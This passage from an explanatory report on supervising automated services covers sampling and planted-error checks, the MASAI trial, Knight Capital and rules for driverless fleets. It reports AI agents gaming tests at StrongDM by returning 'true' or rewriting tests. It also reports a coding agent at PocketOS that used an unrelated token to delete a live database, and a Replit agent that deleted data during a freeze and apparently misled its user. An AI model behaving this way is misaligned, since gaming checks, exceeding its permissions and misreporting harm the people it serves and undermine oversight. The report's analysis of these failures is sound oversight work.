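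The evidence for sending fewer alerts is fairly good. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. Supervisors can also catch more errors with an alarm that flags fewer of them, if they then have time to examine every alert. Suppose the claims software gets 100 of its daily decisions wrong, and an alarm flags 90 of them along with 1% of the correct ones. The supervisors receive about 1,090 alerts, of which only one in 12 is genuine. At ten minutes each, they can examine 480 and will find about 40 errors. If a stricter setting flags 80 errors and only 0.2% of the correct decisions, they receive about 280 alerts, can examine them all in 47 hours, and could find all 80 errors, twice as many as before.

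A person who has to approve every small step soon stops reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical piece of work before presenting it for review. The insurer could group refusals by reason, so that 400 storm refusals appear as one entry with the policy clause and a few complete files attached. Cigna's doctors also worked in batches, but they did not see the evidence.

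Mackworth tested something close to job rotation. People who alternated half an hour at the dial with half an hour's rest didn't show the usual decline. If the claims service's ten supervisors split an eight-hour day at one monitoring screen into half-hour turns, there would be 16 turns, or one or two each. Watching the screen would take eight of their combined 80 hours, enough time for 48 ten-minute cases.

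A supervisor can also record a decision before seeing the software's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar ways of making people think first in an online experiment with 199 participants. These methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. The insurer could reserve this step for doubtful refusals and suspected fraud, where a person's independent view is worth the extra time.

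The evidence for regular practice without the machine is less encouraging than the idea's popularity suggests. The Polish doctors already worked unaided often, because their clinics switched the AI on only on certain days. After the initial period, they did 648 procedures without it and 734 with it. If the AI did cause the decline, working unaided almost half the time didn't prevent it.

What people practise may matter more. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. This suggests that claims supervisors should practise by settling some whole claims from scratch, including routine windscreen claims, instead of rehearsing which buttons to press.

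There is plenty of practical experience with letting workers stop production without penalty, though controlled trials are hard to find. Toyota has long let assembly workers pull a cord when they see a defect. A team leader comes over, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem in time, so a false alarm causes little disruption. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who may halt an agent or demand a rerun, and count this as part of the person's work instead of adding it to a full day. The insurer would also need to change its targets so that, if a lead supervisor pauses storm refusals for two hours, the claims that pile up don't count against anyone's figures for the week.

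## Checking the output by sample and testing the supervisors

The insurer's supervisors can't read every decision, but they can read a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Those conclusions also depend on how many of the sample's errors they notice, so the insurer has to test the supervisors as well as the software.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the supervisors pick 300 decisions at random, examine each one properly and find no errors. If the software gets a share p of its decisions wrong, each check has a 1 − p chance of turning up a correct decision, and n checks have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of turning up nothing else. To set an upper limit on p, statisticians usually ask which error rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

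(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n random checks find no error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 300 checks the limit is 1%. The software may be much better than that, but a clean sample of 300 is still consistent with 1,000 wrong decisions a day out of 100,000.

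A lower limit takes far more work. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions are wrong takes about 30,000 checks with no errors. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than six weeks' work for all ten supervisors. By then the provider may have updated the software, and the earlier checks would apply to a version that the insurer no longer uses. A single error also raises the limit, to about 1.6% in a sample of 300.

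Sampling each kind of decision separately makes better use of the supervisor's time. Suppose 400 of the day's 5,000 refusals are storm claims that the software should have paid. These errors make up 0.4% of all decisions, so a random sample of 300 decisions has a 30% chance of missing them all. A random sample of just 50 refusals has less than a 2% chance of missing them all, because they make up 8% of refusals. Reading 50 refusals takes about four hours. A computer should choose which ones, because a supervisor in a hurry may pick the files that look quickest to read.

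### Planting known errors

The rule of three holds only if reviewers recognise every error they look at. If they catch only a share c of the errors, the chance that a check finds one is c × p, and the limit becomes 3/(c × n). When reviewers catch 60% of errors, 300 clean checks give a limit of about 1.7%, or 1,700 wrong decisions a day, instead of 1%.

To measure c, the insurer needs cases whose answers it already knows. Many airports create such cases by projecting pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. Real threats are very rare, and people are worse at detecting things they rarely see. The projected images give screeners more to find and feedback on their performance (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). They also give the airport a hit rate for each screener.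 Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate is too low. The average hit rate at the airport in the study was 88%.

A high hit rate is weak evidence of skill if the fakes are obvious. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the projected images. About a third looked wrong, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Such flaws appeared in 65% of the images of trays of loose items, compared with 8% of the images of bags. A screener who learns to recognise the flaws could score well without getting any better at finding real guns.

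The insurer can make its planted errors more convincing by starting from real claims. It could take a roof claim that an experienced handler has confirmed as genuine storm damage, keep the photographs and papers, and change the software's decision from payment to refusal for wear and tear. The altered claim would need a hidden tag to stop the false refusal from reaching the claimant. Supervisors should know that the insurer plants errors, but not which claims contain them.

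If the supervisors catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, but another 50 might have given a rather different result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this uncertainty, gives a 95% range for a catch rate c measured on m planted errors:

[c + z²/2m ± z√(c(1 − c)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m), where z = 1.96

With 30 caught out of 50, the range is about 46% to 72%, so the limit that 300 clean checks put on the software's error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 2.2%. With 300 caught out of 500, the range narrows to between 56% and 64%. The insurer could reach 500 over several months, but a figure pooled over that long may hide a recent decline.

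This method only measures how well supervisors catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If everyone at the insurer misreads the same policy clause, nobody will think to plant that misreading as an error. Successful complaints are a good source of new errors to plant, since they show what the supervisors missed.

### Signs of empty review

Supervisors who have stopped reading the files can be spotted in the records. They hardly ever override the software, they take about as long over photographs of a collapsed roof as over a policy that expired last year, and they let through errors planted to test them.

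Planted errors are the best evidence, because the other signs can have innocent explanations. Suppose a supervisor confirms 500 refusals in a row. If the software gets 1% of refusals wrong and the supervisor catches 60% of the errors, the chance of such a run is only about 5%. But if the software is nearly perfect, a careful supervisor would produce the same run, and the insurer doesn't know how good the software is. With planted errors, the insurer knows what the supervisor should have caught, and a supervisor who normally catches 60% of them has only a 1% chance of missing five in a row.

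Regulators have tended to look at how often people override the algorithm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British data protection guidance warns against agreeing with an algorithm too often, because the decisions may then count as solely automated. Green thinks frequent overrides are poor evidence of good supervision, since people often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms. For example, judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

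Supervisors could also easily meet a minimum number of overrides by reversing a few refusals at random. The insurer would learn more if a senior claims handler rechecked a sample of each supervisor's overrides and a sample of the refusals that supervisor let stand.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Random checks mostly cover cases that are almost certainly fine. An alternative is to check the riskiest cases more closely, which a large Swedish trial, MASAI, tested in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

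In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. A radiologist read each mammogram, and a second read only those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women screened compared with 5.0. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller gain, 6.1 compared with 5.1, which could have been chance. At that stage, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

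Detecting more cancers doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, The Lancet, January 2026).

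That difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and it succeeded fairly narrowly, since the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The evidence on sensitivity was stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

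If nobody had read the mammograms with lower risk scores, the saving would have been much larger, but many more cancers would have been missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested MASAI's version of the software on past mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so about one in eight would have had a single reader. It gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but did no better on interval cancers.

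The insurer can't afford to have someone read every refusal properly. But its supervisors could spend ten minutes on each of the 300 riskiest, which would take 50 of their 80 hours, and five minutes on each of 50 random refusals from the rest. The random sample would show whether some risky refusals had been scored too low.

The insurer could also copy the trial's design by randomly assigning refusals to the old or the new checking method. The equivalent of an interval cancer would be a wrong refusal that passed the check and came to light later. Some claimants never complain, so the insurer would need to reopen some old refusals itself as well as count successful complaints.

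### StrongDM's software factory

In February 2026, StrongDM, whose products control who can log in to which computer systems, announced that it had a team making software without human review of the code. The team started in July 2025 with three members. Co-founder McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. People describe what the software should do, and AI agents write, test and revise it until it works.

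The agents soon found ways to pass tests without doing the work. Some wrote code that just returned "true", which was enough to pass a narrow test. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match its code. The team therefore wrote scenarios describing what a user would do from start to finish, and often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. An AI system then judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

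StrongDM's software has to work with services such as Slack and Google Drive, which limit how often a customer can use them. The team had agents build working imitations of six such services, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them without hitting those limits or putting real accounts at risk. The programmer Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked from each service's public technical documentation. A team member later added that the team tested the imitations with popular programs written for the real services.

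At thousands of runs an hour, StrongDM can do 30,000 checks in a day or so, while the insurer's supervisors would need six weeks. But the rule of three requires a random sample of real use, and the scenarios cover only situations the team thought of. A clean result could show that the software handles those situations very reliably, but not how it handles a customer who does something unexpected. The imitations could also be wrong. If an agent misunderstands Slack's documentation when it builds the imitation, and the product contains the same misunderstanding, the two will work together in testing and the error will appear only when the product is used with the real Slack.

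Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticises the arrangement as circular, because the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. It also notes that no standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so a customer who asks how StrongDM tested its software will get an accurate answer that they can't evaluate. If the software fails, there may be nobody who understands it well enough to repair it, and it is unclear who would be liable. The charge of circularity is a little too strong, because StrongDM says people still decide which scenarios the software must handle, so the agents don't supply all the judgement.

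StrongDM doesn't appear to have published any figures on defects in the factory's code. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026, but the purchase is weak evidence about the code's quality. McCarthy suggested that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. Willison estimated this at $20,000 a month and said the method would interest him far less at that price.

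Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, ran a similar automated factory for about four months without anyone reading the code. According to *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026), the experiment ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual work to trace. This is one team's experience and doesn't show that StrongDM's more elaborate checks would fail too.

Osmani concludes that code can go unread only if a machine can check it often, with few resources, and in a way that is hard to cheat. Horthy gives a suitable example, a nightly job that corrects one kind of minor fault and proposes a change short enough for someone to read in the morning. Osmani would keep people reading the code that handles logins and billing. By that standard, StrongDM chose a risky product to start with.

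### AI checkers with shared blind spots

Seemann (2026) points out in *Releasing AI-generated software* that reading code was never a guarantee either. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop routinely reviewing code written by AI, because their approval becomes a formality. Monperrus wants AI agents to review it instead, with people stepping in when an agent's confidence is low or the change is risky.

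AI reviewers find many real bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from the history of public software projects and gave AI reviewers the changes that had introduced them. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 72% of the bugs in its top five comments, for about $3 per change. A model from the same family released five months earlier identified 48%. Results were up to 25.5% worse on code from two large private projects, where reviewers more often needed to know something about the rest of the system.

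The researchers chose these bugs so that about half had got past human reviewers. The best AI reviewer found 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed. Together, people and the AI caught 82%. If they had missed bugs independently, the figure would have been 86%, so the bugs that people overlook also seem to be somewhat harder for AI. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found, and it doesn't penalise false alarms.

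False alarms matter when a reviewer has to accept or reject the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten AI models pairs of programs, one that met a request and one that didn't. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models told the two programs apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs. They had limited information and might do better with more, but a company that relied on any of them in this way would get little protection.

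Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If they have the same blind spots, the figure is still 20%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured where a panel of nine AI judges fell between these extremes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 in 1,000, when independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of r, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

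k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding judges does not remove the correlation, so even 1,000 would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

Using models from different companies helps to some extent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, so this problem may not shrink as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it themselves, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from the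 judge's own company.

The reviewer may also copy the misunderstanding from the work it is checking. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model writes faulty code, the tests it then writes often contain the same fault. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), assigning the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation from its code or explanations. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs a separate statement of what the code should do, because otherwise it can only compare the code with itself.

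Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. The measurements above suggest this would help, but much less than the number of models implies.

The insurer could easily run into this problem. Suppose the policy covers storms with gusts above 75 kilometres an hour, but the claims software requires steady winds of that speed. An AI checker given the software's explanation may pass it because it is consistent. The insurer would do better to have an experienced claims handler write 100 test claims from the policy itself, with the correct decisions, before seeing what the software does. It should also test the AI checker with the same planted errors as the human supervisors. If both miss the same ones, using two kinds of checker protects the insurer less than it seemed to.

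### Making the institution prove that supervision works

Many organisations add a human supervisor without testing whether that person catches errors. Green surveyed 41 policies on human supervision of government algorithms and found that they rest on the assumption that it works. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't supervise algorithms in the way the policies require. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Green argues that such policies make matters worse, because they reassure the public about flawed algorithms and shift the blame to junior staff when something goes wrong.

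Green proposes assuming that human supervision doesn't work until the institution that wants to rely on it shows that it does. A government agency would first justify using the algorithm at all. If it planned to have people supervise the algorithm, it would test the arrangement in experiments, initially with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would have to publish its case, get approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the supervisors once the system was running. Green also thinks that too much human involvement could make the results worse if an algorithm is trustworthy and a decision needs little discretion.

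Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider how difficult it would be to prove that human oversight works. Experiments take time and people trained to run them, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It isn't clear how often to repeat the experiments when the software or the staff change. Some goals also have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

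A checklist is much cheaper. An auditor can confirm that there is a stop button and that supervisors have been trained on automation bias. But Langer and colleagues accept that a company could pass with poor supervisors, and suggest adding an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise warns that merely having supervisors can create an illusion of control, but acknowledges that standard evaluation methods may not be good enough to test for it.

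Under this compromise, an ineffective arrangement can still pass a checklist. Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds, had the qualifications and authority that a checklist would require. A few planted errors would have tested whether they were reading what they signed.

For a service like the insurer's, the time required is a weak objection to Green's demand. Reviewing 50 planted errors takes about four hours, and the insurer could repeat the exercise after every major update. Langer and colleagues' point about fairness is harder to answer. A planted error can show whether a supervisor notices that a valid policy has been treated as expired, but not whether they would notice that the software refuses more claims from one neighbourhood than from another. Each refusal might look reasonable on its own. To find such a pattern, the insurer would have to compare refusal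 rates for similar claims across thousands of files and decide how large a difference it was prepared to defend.

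## Stopping the service, putting harm right and keeping records

The insurer can use sampling and planted errors to detect faults in its claims service, but someone still has to stop the fault and repair the damage. Suppose an update on a Friday evening makes the software treat some recently renewed policies as expired. It now gets 2% of its 100,000 daily decisions wrong, always by refusing a claim.

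### What to do, in order

The insurer has little control over how severe a fault will be, but it can do a lot to limit how long one lasts. This fault causes 2,000 wrong refusals a day for three days, so by Monday evening there are 6,000 to trace. If the insurer had caught it within an hour, there would be about 83.

| Step | What the insurer does | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that refusals have risen from 5,000 a day to 7,000 | Lead supervisor |
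| Limit | Holds back refusal letters that haven't gone out | Preset caps, then the lead supervisor |
| Stop | Pauses refusals for expired policies | Lead supervisor |
| Move to a safe state | Keeps payments running and has people handle urgent claims | Head of claims |
| Find everyone affected | Searches all decisions made since the update | Complaints manager |
| Correct | Reopens the claims, pays them and writes to the claimants | Complaints manager |
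| Report | Tells regulators and the board what happened | Compliance officer |
| Restart | Tests the repaired software and signs for its return | Head of claims |

Limiting the service comes before stopping it because limiting requires less certainty. If the rise in refusals turns out to have a harmless explanation, holding the letters for an afternoon will have caused almost no disruption. Reporting has a less fixed place in this order, since some regulators want a report within a day, long before the insurer has corrected everything.

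The insurer can't rely on complaints to find everyone affected. If its records show only that the software refused a claim, someone has to read all 21,000 refusals from those three days. At ten minutes each, that would take the ten supervisors almost 44 working days. If the records also show the reason for each refusal, the insurer can pick out the "expired" policies and compare them with its list of renewals in minutes. Reopening the 6,000 claims by hand would still take 1,000 hours. It therefore makes sense to run them through the repaired software and have people check every claim it refuses again, plus a sample of the rest.

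### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

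Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg without it.

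In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

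When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag activated Power Peg, which had no counter and so kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as the market opened. But their screen sent no alerts, lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the account's limit, so a viewer had to know it already. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the large ones were coming from.

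Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers tried to diagnose the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began making the same error as the eighth. Most of the 45 minutes therefore passed after staff had noticed the fault, at an average cost of over $10 million a minute. Staff who don't yet understand a fault should usually stop the system before looking for the cause.

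### Limits that apply before a trade

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that act before an order reaches an exchange. The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look wrong in price or size or seem to be duplicates.

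Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight acquired positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second, and one at $200 million in under 90 seconds.

The rule also makes senior people responsible for the controls. The firm must keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The wording was a drafting error he hadn't noticed, but the SEC counted it as a violation.

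A correctly worded certificate would have done little good, because Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under the rule, far less than it lost when the router malfunctioned.

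### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, written before the outcome was clear.

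The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so it needed a token, a digital key that lets software give Railway commands, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the live database. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

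The volume's backups were lost too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane passing on the news on 27 April, three days after the deletion. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, but the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

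The two accounts differ on permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower ones, limited to a single project or environment, but admitted that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have kept the agent away from the live data. But narrower tokens limit where someone can act rather than what they can do, so a token created for changing live domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

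### Why preset limits act faster than supervisors

No supervisor could have stepped in during those nine seconds. A token with narrower permissions would have made the command fail. A delay before deletion would have let PocketOS reverse it, and Railway already allowed 48 hours for deletions made through its website. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the company later added the same delay to the route the agent used. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have spared the rental companies most of that Saturday's disruption.

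PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice, and that the systems an agent uses must enforce the limits. The insurer should likewise have its bank enforce the daily cap on payments, so that a fault in the claims software can't remove it.

A payment cap doesn't limit wrong refusals, so refusals need a separate cap. If the service runs around the clock, it normally refuses about 208 claims an hour, and the faulty update raises this to about 292. A cap of 260 an hour would stop the refusal letters after 53 minutes, even with no supervisor on duty, and limit the wrong refusals to about 74 instead of 6,000.

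A storm could trip both caps when nothing is wrong with the software. A false alarm on refusals would cause a few hours' delay, but one on payments could leave people without money for a hotel, so someone on call must be able to raise the payment cap quickly.

Restoring from a backup also depends on noticing the fault before the last clean copy is deleted. According to *Backups*, Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. A customer who finds on the tenth day that software has been corrupting records no longer has a clean daily copy and must restore a weekly one, if they scheduled any.

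### When stopping is dangerous

Bainbridge accepted that a machine can shut itself down if that is simple and cheap. Stopping some services is neither simple nor cheap. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance, as some did in the San Francisco blackout, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. A pump supplying a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure can't simply switch off.

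The danger of stopping takes longer to appear in a service such as Utah's automated prescription renewals. If the state halted it after a serious error, nobody would be harmed that day, but some patients would run out of tablets within weeks. The operator therefore needs to arrange in advance for clinics to take over urgent renewals, and should know how many they can handle.

Stopping only part of a service often helps. The insurer can pause refusals and keep paying claims, because a few days of overpayments would probably do less harm than leaving every claimant without money. If the fault is in the payments, it can pause the large ones and let small ones through.

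### California's rules for driverless fleets

Police and firefighters can't tell a driverless car to move, so they need to reach someone who can. This was sometimes hard during the blackout. Since 1 July 2026 California has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice link in the car. The person who answers must be aware of the car's situation, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A call centre that only takes messages therefore wouldn't comply.

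Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and stay out. The deadline seems to apply to giving the instruction, so cars stuck in traffic may take longer to leave. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate the closure.

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, an officer can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car was a clear danger to others. The DMV can then demand video and data on the car's speed, steering and braking. The law firm Covington says on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that officers could issue notices from July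 2026, while the State Assembly's paper gives January.

The notice carries no set penalty, and it's unclear what the DMV must do when it gets one. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may learn of an offence only if the company that committed it forwards the notice. California has reason to be wary of relying on companies for this information. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permit following claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

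At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. After Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews that August, the department had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. Under the new rules, it can limit the number of cars, restrict the hours, roads or weather in which they drive, or require a person on board.

The California DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The cars may still use other streets. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too.

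Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and later told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It issued a recall and resumed the service, but its cars entered a work zone again. This time, before it can resume freeway rides, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

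The ban may make passengers who now travel with human drivers less safe. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driverless miles, most of them presumably on ordinary streets. The rate on freeways may differ, so the figure is a weak argument against closing only the freeways.

### Texas

Texas requires less in advance. Under a law that took full effect in late May 2026, a company needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. To get it, the company mainly has to certify that its vehicles meet listed conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law and reach a safe state if the system fails. The law sets no minimum test mileage. The company must give emergency services a plan explaining how to reach its support staff, but the law doesn't impose California's 30-second limit. The state can suspend or restrict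 an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that had blocked first responders. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane in March and another that drove into floodwater in April.

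Texas may be stricter than California on traffic offences. Its law treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator, so police can in principle issue the company an ordinary ticket with a fine. California's notice gives the regulator more information about what the car did, but only if the regulator receives it.

### Records for a later inquiry

An inquiry into a serious failure will need to establish what each person knew at the time and what they could have done about it, so the insurer has to start collecting this information before anything goes wrong.

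| What the inquiry asks | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| What did the software do, and to whom? | Each decision, with its time, reason, software version and the information used |
| What could the supervisors see? | The figures and alerts on their screens at each moment, including any delay |
| Who received a warning? | The recipients of each alert, and when each of them opened it |
| Who could have stopped it? | Who was on duty, and what their logins allowed them to do that day |
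| What did they do? | Pauses, overrides, calls and messages, with times |
| Who approved the change? | The tests done before the update, known problems, and the name of whoever released it |

The records have to show what each person knew separately from what they had the power to do. The insurer's list of duties may say that the lead supervisor can pause refusals, but if an administrator removed that permission by mistake in March, the supervisor couldn't have stopped the refusals they saw climbing in April. Someone can also have the power to act without knowing there is a problem. At Knight, staff with the authority to act may have had 97 emails in their inboxes, but the SEC found that Knight had never set those emails up as alerts, and a manager who overlooks a routine email is in a different position from one who ignores an alarm.

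An AI agent's own explanation can't replace these records. After the deletion at PocketOS, Cursor wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model produces such text from patterns in its training and the conversation, and that the text may simply be what an angry user expects to hear. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also appears to have misled him about whether he could recover the data, and he might not have tried if he had believed it.

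The insurer should store its records where neither the claims software nor the people running it can alter them. It also has to keep them for years. The fine on TSB's chief information officer came five years after the bank's failure, and after that long most people can't reliably remember who said what on a particular afternoon. Privacy law limits how long a company may keep personal data, but the insurer can delete medical details and photographs once a claim is closed for good and still keep the times, reasons and names of staff.

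The insurer can test its records by picking a refusal from six months ago and asking an employee from another department to find out who was on duty, what they could see and whether they could have stopped it. If the employee has to ask the supervisors what they remember, the records are incomplete.

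## Establishing who compensates the people harmed

Even with complete records of a failure, the people it harmed have to find someone with a legal duty to pay them. How easy this is depends a great deal on whether they lost money or were injured.

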